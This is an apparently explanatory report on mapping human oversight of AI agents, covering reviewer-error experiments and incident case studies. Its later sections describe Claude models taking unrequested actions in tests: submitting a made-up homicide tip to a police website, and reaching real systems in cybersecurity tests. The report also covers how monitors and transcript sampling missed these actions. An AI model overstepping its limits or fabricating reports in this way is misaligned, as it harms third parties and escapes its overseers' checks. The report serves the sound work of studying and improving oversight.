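Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, came closest to testing whether people can map their own oversight. They watched 19 developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the task. The researchers compared the diagrams with recordings of the sessions and added steps the developers had left out.

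These omissions matter because the developers were drawing their own work immediately after doing it. But the researchers did not report how many steps were missing or whether they were important checks. They had also shown participants an older model of supervision before the drawing, which may have influenced what participants included.

The diagrams showed that developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it, a difference that a standard blueprint could easily hide. While waiting, some supervised another agent, and one reported doing other work or watching YouTube. On a blueprint, the human row should be blank for this stretch while the agent's row continues, because drawing "developer supervises" across the whole run would wrongly suggest that the developer monitored the agent throughout.

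Park and colleagues then examined 102 Reddit threads. Developers there described delegating some supervision to other agents. For example, one agent might review another's code and send it back until it passed. A blueprint should put this review in an agent row, even if the team calls the reviewing agent a "supervisor". The oversight handoff comes where a person receives the result or an alarm. One developer's setup, for instance, froze communication between two agents and alerted the developer if anything strange happened.

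### Adding unplanned work to a blueprint

A mapper could use these findings by watching people work before asking them to draw a map. A useful interview question is "What did you do the last time the system's decision seemed wrong?" because people can answer it by describing a specific event. Asking "How do you oversee the system?" may lead them to repeat the policy instead.

The mapper can then add the unplanned work in a different colour, with a date and a note on whether it came from observation or an interview.

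| What the field work finds | What to put on the blueprint |
|---|---|
| A driver lets someone off near a stop | The action in the onstage row, the reason, and whether the driver has permission |
| A nurse chooses a good moment to call a doctor | The call in the backstage row, with the time and knowledge it takes |
| A support worker takes over after a long chat | The number of messages before the handoff |
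| A developer does something else while an agent runs | A gap in the human row, with its usual length |
| A ward's safety discussion often has no leader | The discussion, marked as a fail point |

The mapper should also ask what would happen if each piece of unplanned work stopped. A company might accept passengers receiving fewer apologies, but a hospital that would otherwise miss kidney injuries needs to make the work part of someone's job and allow time for it.

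Recording repair work could benefit the people who do it. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations undervalue this work because it is hidden. A hospital that never counted nurses' calls to doctors could give the nurses more patients without realising that it had removed the time they needed to persuade the doctors.

### The risk of surveillance

Visibility also has risks for workers. Sohn and colleagues warn that making the drivers' work visible "should not mean converting mediation into additional metrics or surveillance". They would prefer services to reconsider who has to explain decisions, who may depart from them and who is accountable.

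At Shucle, for example, a driver might tell a researcher about dropping passengers near their stops. If the operator added this to its blueprint and a manager started counting such drop-offs, drivers might follow the route exactly or stop talking to researchers. Either response would make the next blueprint less accurate. The same could happen with the measures that Reid and colleagues suggest for reviewers, such as how long each case stays open. A reviewer who knows that closing a case after thirty seconds looks bad can leave it open for three minutes without reading any more of it.

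This objection does not justify leaving everything hidden. It matters a great deal to passengers whether their driver speeds, and to patients whether anyone acts on an alert. An organisation cannot fix a dangerous shortcut that its staff must keep secret. But it should usually look for the cause first. If drivers speed because the system quotes arrival times they cannot otherwise meet, warning them without changing those times will not help much.

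To reduce the risk, the mapper can combine accounts from many workers, show roles instead of names, and let workers correct the map before managers see it. Tests with planted errors can measure how many the whole arrangement catches without scoring each person. The organisation should also say in advance which dangers the mapper would have to report.

These precautions work better for a large group of drivers than for a small team. The refund shop has only one reviewer, so removing the name from the blueprint would not protect that person. The manager would have to promise not to punish the reviewer for admitting to the thirty-second glances, and the reviewer would have to believe that promise.

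## Experiments on people taking over from or checking automation

Even if the manager keeps that promise, the reviewer cannot say how many wrong refunds get through a careful check, because people are unaware of the errors they miss. Experimenters can count missed errors because they know in advance where the errors are. They can also measure how long a person needs to take over from a machine. A mapper can use their results to fill in the boxes labelled "human reviews" and "human takes over", although no laboratory rate will fit a particular service exactly.

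### The hard cases and the lost practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

Automation also removes the practice that would prepare the operator for this. Manual skills fade when people stop using them, and people learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The refund shop could have the same problem, because a reviewer who used to decide every refund knows what an ordinary one looks like, but a replacement who has seen only flagged cases may not.

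Watching automation is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Managers sometimes made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The shop's log of 100 "reviewed" refunds a day has the same weakness.

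Bainbridge also argued that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the person can. This is convincing for a chemical plant but less so for refunds, because the shop's reviewer can open the order and look at the photograph of the lamp without keeping pace with the computer, although lack of time is still the reviewer's main constraint.

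One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The shop could have its reviewer decide ten randomly chosen refunds a day without seeing the agent's decision. At six minutes each, this would take an hour of the reviewer's 270 minutes. That is a large share, but it would keep the reviewer in practice and provide the sample of unflagged cases that the shop lacks.

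Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument, supported by other people's studies. A 1995 experiment tested part of it by giving people an expert system, an early kind of AI, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while using the system. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

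### How long drivers take to regain control

Researchers have studied takeovers most closely in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. The driver may watch a video but must take control when the car issues a takeover request. An international standard defines takeover time as the interval from this request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers end the interval when the driver's hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, ends it at the driver's first deliberate input, usually a small turn of the wheel or a press on the brake.

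An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular driver or road. The average was only 1.14 seconds in another dataset, which covered 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues note that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

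A driver's first deliberate input may come well before they have proper control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The second stage lasted up to 21.2 seconds. Recording only the button press would therefore miss more than half of the average takeover time.

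*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* also reports that drivers tend to take over more slowly when they are doing something else, and Liang and colleagues single out mentally demanding activities. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. Older drivers were slower in some studies but not all. Liang and colleagues list 23 such factors, many of them linked, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

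The car's designers also have to decide how early to ask the driver to take over. Researchers commonly test a 7-second warning, though some have found it too short, and recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared recommended warnings with measured takeovers. The average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left about six more seconds, which drivers need to steer or brake safely after taking control. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

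Some cars give drivers far less time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations that their steering systems could not handle. The vehicles warned the driver about half a second before leaving the lane. A blueprint would correctly show "car requests takeover" followed by "driver takes over", although hardly any driver could take over that quickly.

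### What carries over to office work

The takeover times measured in drivers, which are in seconds, do not apply to office work. A driver who looks up can see the road, but a support worker who takes over a chat has to find out what has already happened. Bainbridge's plant operators are a closer comparison, since some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Office work is also less urgent than driving, since a refund can usually wait while someone reads the file.

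The measurement method does carry over. Clicking "accept" on an escalated chat is equivalent to pressing the takeover button, so a mapper should time how long the employee takes to do something that requires understanding the case, such as asking a question the agent had not already asked.

The mapper should also record more than the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues report that most takeovers are fairly quick and a few are very slow. Suppose an employee needs 2 minutes to understand each of nine escalated chats and 12 minutes to understand a tenth. The average is 3 minutes, so a three-minute limit looks adequate, but it is too short for the tenth customer, whose case is probably the most complicated.

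Driving research helps much less with errors that the automation doesn't flag, because the car in these studies usually alerts the driver to take over. When the refund agent is confidently wrong, the reviewer has to find the error without an alert.

### Checking text that an AI has drafted

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors to answer patients' messages in a simulated inbox. An AI tool appeared to have drafted replies to 18 messages, and the researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

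The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged. The doctors were qualified and the task was familiar, so lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. However, the sample was small, and no real patient could be harmed by a mistake. Doctors also make errors in replies they write themselves, so the experiment does not show that drafts make replies worse overall.

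Reviewers can do much better with other kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd on the page. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is absent. A clinician checking these notes might correct a garbled drug name but overlook a missing allergy.

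In one simulation the review describes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. The scribe's designers planned for appointments of about ten minutes, so editing at that pace would use nearly half of the appointment.

### Where the checking of an agent's code stops

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied more closely how people check an agent's work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the basic checks supplied. The instructions included a warning that these checks did not cover every requirement.

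Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. The rest got through for different reasons:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a sensible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
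| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would immediately see that the total was wrong, because it should have been zero.

The table shows that checking activity is a poor measure of oversight. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did some checking beyond what the task required, and a log would record it, but the checks often could not have revealed the defect. For instance, asking the agent to "check the code" looks like a review but leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong.

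Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign of success. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the extra time may partly be a result of success, since finding a defect creates work. Long pauses without typing were also more common when people succeeded, probably because they were reading or thinking, so measuring effort by keystrokes could easily penalise the better reviewers.

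The overall rate was 39%, but rates for individual defects ranged from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the billing defect. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### How the agent's work appears on the screen

People who check an agent's work may also have trouble finding the relevant evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users currently must either trust the agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or read through the record of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make that record easier to use. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a web-browsing agent.

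One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

The third study compared the agent's usual record with an improved one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the improved record, in 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the improved record, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study is too small to settle much, but it seems people can be reassured by a tidy checklist even when it doesn't reveal the agent's errors. In an earlier study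 in the same series, participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its scenarios resemble the two $450 lamp refunds, in which each payment was allowed but the total was not. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

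The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
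| The same facts, with the relevant events linked | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of linking the events is less certain, because after adjustment the difference between the last two screens could plausibly have been zero. The linked version also did no better than the log when a violation depended on several steps in a chain. The linked statements in the experiment were always correct, but the software that would have to find such connections in practice detected 89% of violations when the researchers tested it.

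Unsafe requests are much rarer in use than in the experiment, so the linked screen could block many more harmless requests for each unsafe one it stops than the table suggests. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the linked screen would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description and block about 58 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for a $50,000 payment, but for routine file edits, people would probably soon look for a way to switch the screen off.

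### Everyday users and standing rules

Most of these participants had technical backgrounds or a single decision to concentrate on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry. The 113 participants in the analysis each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

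People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven that exceeded the assistant's task. They spent about eight seconds per action. Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% allowed and many travellers would appreciate. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The 40% therefore measures how often people let the assistant exceed its task, and it overstates how often they made a mistake.

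Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, ask each time, or never allow. Such rules could reduce the number of requests. In this group, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, more than in the group asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Yan assigned some of the later participants to this group without randomising, which weakens the comparison. An "ask the user" rule settles very little in advance, so someone mapping a blueprint still has to find out what users do when the agent asks.

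### What should travel with the case

The Taobao experiment did not vary what workers learned about each case when they took over from the agent, so it cannot show whether a full transcript, a short summary or a warning about the customer's mood would have helped most. There is little evidence on this for chatbots. A company could test it by randomly giving employees one of two kinds of summary and comparing how often customers had to repeat themselves, how long cases took and how often employees decided correctly.

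Better evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over to each other at the end of a shift. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of nine hospitals that trained junior doctors on children's wards to use a handover structure called I-PASS, named for its five parts. These parts could be adapted for an agent that passes on a refused refund.

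| Part of I-PASS | In the hospital | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much harm a wrong decision could do, and how soon |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | What the customer asked for and what the agent did |
| Action list | What remains to be done, and when | What the employee has to decide, and by when |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | What the agent could not check |
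| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The employee restates the problem to the customer |

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

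The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept the old handovers, so other improvements during the same period could explain part of the drop. This is less likely because injuries that better care could not have prevented hardly changed, which suggests that the patients had not simply become less ill. The programme also included training, observation and feedback, so the five headings alone might achieve much less.

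Software handoffs most often lack the final part of I-PASS. An agent can fill in the first four parts automatically, but only the employee can show that they have understood. They can do this by restating the problem to the customer, which takes perhaps twenty seconds and lets the customer correct any mistake immediately. On a blueprint, this would be an extra arrow from the employee to the customer before the decision.

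### Annotating the box

The record beside each handoff already lists how much time the person has and what they see. A mapper can use these experiments to add the share of errors the person is likely to catch. The table gives starting points for all three.

| Human box | Time taken | Information shown | Unsafe, wrong or unrequested items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer checks an agent's code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | About 6 minutes when the defect got through, 11 when fixed | Code, requirements and basic checks that pass | 39%, ranging from 8% to 75% by defect |
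| User approves one action (Hossain and colleagues) | 16 seconds | Short description | 45% |
| User approves one action (Hossain and colleagues) | 33 seconds | Original instruction, exact action and linked events | 76% |
| Everyday user approves every action (Yan) | About 8 seconds | Plain description | 60% |

A designer without local data might write "six minutes; order and messages on another screen; catches perhaps 40% of errors, not yet measured". This note is rough but much more useful than "human reviews". The earlier refund example assumed that a proper check finds 75% of errors, which now looks optimistic. At 39%, the reviewer would catch about three wrong refunds a day instead of six.

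Writing a separate rate for each kind of error would be better still. The shop's reviewer might notice most duplicate refunds, because the order history shows them, but very few photographs that customers copied from the internet. A single average would hide how rarely the reviewer notices those photographs.

### From the laboratory to a live service

Laboratory experiments can overstate how often people catch errors in a live service, because participants know they are being studied, make only a few decisions, and see errors often. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, while a reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month has much less reason to expect another.

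They can also be too low, because participants are working with unfamiliar material and have little to lose. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem to deserve more effort. An experienced reviewer with a reputation to protect, and perhaps colleagues to ask, may do better.

Another difference in live services is that people can ignore the AI. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used the AI's drafts only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live trials seldom used drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. These findings are reassuring compared with the simulation in which doctors sent flawed drafts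 unedited. If clinicians chose drafts at random and missed two-thirds of the errors, about 13% of flawed drafts would reach patients. But clinicians presumably choose drafts that look good, including fluent ones with hidden errors.

The experiments are therefore more dependable for comparing designs and finding where checks fail than for predicting what share of errors a reviewer will catch. A company has to measure its own catch rate, and small tests are less precise than they seem. If the shop plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches 8, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be between about 19% and 64%. With 100 planted errors and 40 caught, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. Planting 100 errors at four a day would take 25 working days.

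Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can reduce this risk by telling the reviewer in advance that some cases are tests and identifying each one afterwards, before any money moves. Telling the reviewer the results may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how they had done after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may account for some of the improvement.

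## Incidents and deployed services traced step by step

A company that plants test errors knows when one gets past its reviewer, but after a real incident, people have to work this out from their records. In five cases, public documents describe both the planned human check and either what happened or what was meant to happen next. Two come from tests of models made by the AI company Anthropic, and the others involve an airline's chatbot, a robotaxi service and a state's plan for automatic prescription renewals.

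### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions the company's Claude models took on real websites during tests and staff projects, including submitting sensitive forms and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

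The best-documented case began at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that an automated test had asked the model to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page with a tip form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

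The planned safeguard was a list of prohibitions that barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive. The list did not mention forms in general, so the model had to judge whether a made-up tip was destructive. No published account mentions a person who approved submissions or watched the run.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tests had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic adds that it also relies on other defences because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Better instructions would be worthwhile, but they are not an oversight handoff, because no person receives anything to check.

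Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the same date, but Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable. By their date, the full delay was 81 days, so telling them as soon as Anthropic discovered the tip would have shortened it by only nine days.

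Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also meant that nobody tried to follow up the tip or asked who had sent it, which might have revealed the problem sooner.

The table redraws the incident as a service blueprint. The police are in the customer row, although they never asked for the service.

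| From top to bottom | Before the run | 18 July | 18 July to 28 September | 28 September to 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Public page with a tip form | Anonymous tip | Tip in the site's records, marked as spam | Anthropic's notice to the police and public report |
| Police actions | Run the website | None | None; unaware of the tip | Learn of the tip, find it and object to the delay |
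| *Line of interaction* | | | | |
| Agent's actions on the website | None | Submits the form | None | None |
| *Line of visibility* | | | | |
| Agent's work out of sight | Receives a list of prohibitions | Chooses a task and makes up the tip | None | None |
| Anthropic staff | Set up the test | **No reported check before submission** | **Review other transcripts; do not find the tip** | Find the tip, review the case and tell the police |
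| *Line of internal interaction* | | | | |
| Support processes | Live internet access | Recording of the run | Stored transcript | Transcript for the technical review |

Nobody would normally blueprint a test like this, because it has no customer. The agent visited pages at random, so nobody had planned to involve the police. But a blueprint drawn beforehand could have shown the missing approval if the mapper had put "owner of any website the agent visits" in the top row. The arrow from the agent's form to that owner would have crossed the line of interaction, and the mapper would have had to ask who at Anthropic saw a form before it went out. The blueprint would have shown the ten-week delay only if the mapper had also asked how soon anyone would read the transcript.

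In another incident Fortune mentions, a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". A blueprint of that task might well have included the stop, which would have made it look safer than the blueprint of the police test.

### A network that was supposed to be closed

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than a group of incidents it began disclosing in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were meant to work in a simulation with no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the environment online. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) identifies the partner as a company called Irregular.

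The failed handoff here was between two organisations and concerned who would make sure the network was closed. Nobody appears to have noticed during the tests. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs.

The review had missed another incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the search overlooked one set. Staff found that set, which contained an incident from January, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. A search for lapses, like the refund shop's search for unreviewed refunds, has to start from a list of everything the agent under review did.

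A blueprint would probably not have exposed the open network. Anyone at Anthropic who described the test would have said that it was offline, and the mapper would have drawn it that way. Alfrink's line of internal responsibility would have marked the boundary with Irregular and might have prompted someone to ask who confirmed that the connection was off, but "Irregular does" would have sounded like a good answer. A more reliable check would be for software inside the environment to try to load an outside web page before every run and cancel the run if the page loaded.

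Reading a sample of transcripts would not have helped much either. Suppose someone had read 1% of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, and could recognise an incident on sight. The chance of including at least one of the six relevant runs is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%.

For an even chance, the reader would need to get through about 11% of the runs, or more than 15,000 transcripts.

Sampling works far better when incidents are common. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Someone who read ten of the 43 transcripts at random would have had about a 93% chance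 of seeing at least one of the nine. AISI had deliberately left the internet on, as was then its standard practice, so an accurate blueprint would have shown the open connection. Its mapper would still have needed to ask whether a person stood between the agent and the outside world.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, because a scan that catches only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. Anthropic also already knew about the four when it began the wider search. On a blueprint, Claude's review belongs in an AI row, with a person drawn only where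 somebody reads what Claude reports.

### Faster alerts

John Strand, who owns a security company, told CPO Magazine that it was "negligent" to detect such behaviour only by reviewing logs afterwards. He wants AI developers to monitor for it continuously. Security companies sell this kind of monitoring, but the dates in these cases support his argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since introduced faster handoffs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a check that runs while the model works. If the check detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A mapper should draw the block in a software row, with the human box after it. The person no longer has to stop the agent but still has to work out what happened and whether to tell anyone outside the company.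 In the Philadelphia case, this took nine or ten days.

OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, Fortune (2026) reports, and pause the activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. The automatic pause is a good default because the agent stops even if everyone is busy. But staff who are tired of pauses could learn to clear alerts quickly, so the blueprint should state what someone has to do before an alert counts as resolved.

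The 30-minute limit also covers only part of the delay. The time during which an agent can do harm unsupervised is

time until detection + time until someone responds.

The police tip took 72 days to detect, so a 30-minute response would have brought the total to 72 days and 30 minutes. The August check, as Anthropic described it, might not have shortened that time, because the test was meant to use live websites and the model could fill in a form without escaping from anything.

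Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report when it tested them, according to Bot Mutiny. The company already knew about those cases, so it is not yet clear how the tools will handle new ones. For now, it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a better safeguard while it lasts, because it does not depend on recognising a bad action.

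### An airline chatbot's wrong answer

An older case shows that a handoff to a human may achieve little even when the customer reaches someone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered what the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt in November 2022, after Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this.

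Moffatt bought tickets, travelled and applied for the refund within days. Employees then handled the claim, which was the planned human check, and refused it in line with the website. In February 2023, about 12 weeks after the conversation, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

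A year later, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

The customer discovered this error only because the refund claim failed. A customer who got the same wrong answer and gave up after the first refusal would have left no sign of the error. Moffatt also had a screenshot, which most people would not think to take.

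A blueprint drawn beforehand would have had a fair chance of revealing the cause. The bereavement policy belongs in the support row, with one arrow to the website and another to the chatbot. A mapper who drew both arrows would naturally ask who makes sure that the website and the chatbot match. The blueprint would also have shown employees reviewing refund claims, which could easily have looked like an adequate safeguard. To see that it was not, the mapper would have needed to know whether those employees could honour a promise the chatbot had made by mistake. The employee who answered Moffatt understood the error but either lacked the authority to honour the promise or chose not to.

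The chatbot could only give information, not pay refunds. An agent that could pay refunds might have spared Moffatt the dispute, but it might also have paid every other customer who received the same wrong answer before anyone noticed the error.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but can request help from a remote employee. The employee answers a question or suggests a route, while the vehicle stays in control. A passenger may see only that the car has stopped for a moment, so this exchange happens below the line of visibility.

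On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's vehicles stopped in the street, and the company suspended its service that evening. It explained what had happened three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The vehicles are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a vehicle sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

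Unlike the failure involving the police tip, this one was obvious to anyone stuck behind a stopped car. People were staffing the human check, but requests arrived faster than they could answer them.

The queueing formula that Besanson uses would not have predicted the backlog, because it assumes that cases arrive independently, and a power cut makes hundreds of vehicles send the same request within minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 employees each answer one request a minute. If 300 requests arrive evenly over ten minutes, the employees answer 200 in that time, and the last vehicle waits about 5 minutes. If 600 arrive, they still answer 200, and the last vehicle waits about 20 minutes, four times as long.

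Bitner and colleagues advise mapping a service as it usually happens, but a blueprint of an ordinary day would have shown the request and the reply correctly and missed this problem. A separate blueprint for a city-wide power cut would have helped if it had included the number of requests and what a car does while it waits. Stopping is a sensible default for one vehicle that needs help on a quiet street, but it causes new problems when dozens of vehicles stop at junctions.

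Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and would now adjust them to its current scale. It also planned to send vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This decision to reduce handoffs may be right, since the vehicles handled most dark signals well. But people will check fewer of these choices, so Waymo should compare the vehicles' mistakes at dark signals before and after the change.

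### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew some routine prescriptions. The state planned to withdraw human review in stages. Doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew medicines in that class on its own. The system would still pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

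The state announced this change in advance, but it would be easy to misread on a blueprint. A box labelled "doctor reviews renewal" would be accurate only for the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Since some medicines are far more common than others, review might end for a popular class while doctors still checked every renewal in a rarer one. The label should therefore be "doctor reviews until renewal 250 in this class". It should also name anything that would restart the review, such as a new version of the model.

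The number 250 provides less assurance than it may seem to. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, and could be relied on to notice every error, the true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 10,000 later renewals, that would allow up to about 120 errors. If the doctors noticed only 40% of errors, close to the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed hidden defects, the limit would rise to about 3%, or 300 errors.

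These are upper limits, and the real rate could be much lower. Renewing a medicine that a patient already takes is also one of the safer tasks to automate. A sensible compromise would be for doctors to keep reviewing a small random sample of each class indefinitely, so that they might notice if the system got worse.

### How the handoffs differed

The five handoffs had different problems, and a remedy for one would often do nothing for another.

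| Case | Planned check or limit | Problem with the handoff | Who noticed, and when | Would an earlier blueprint have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
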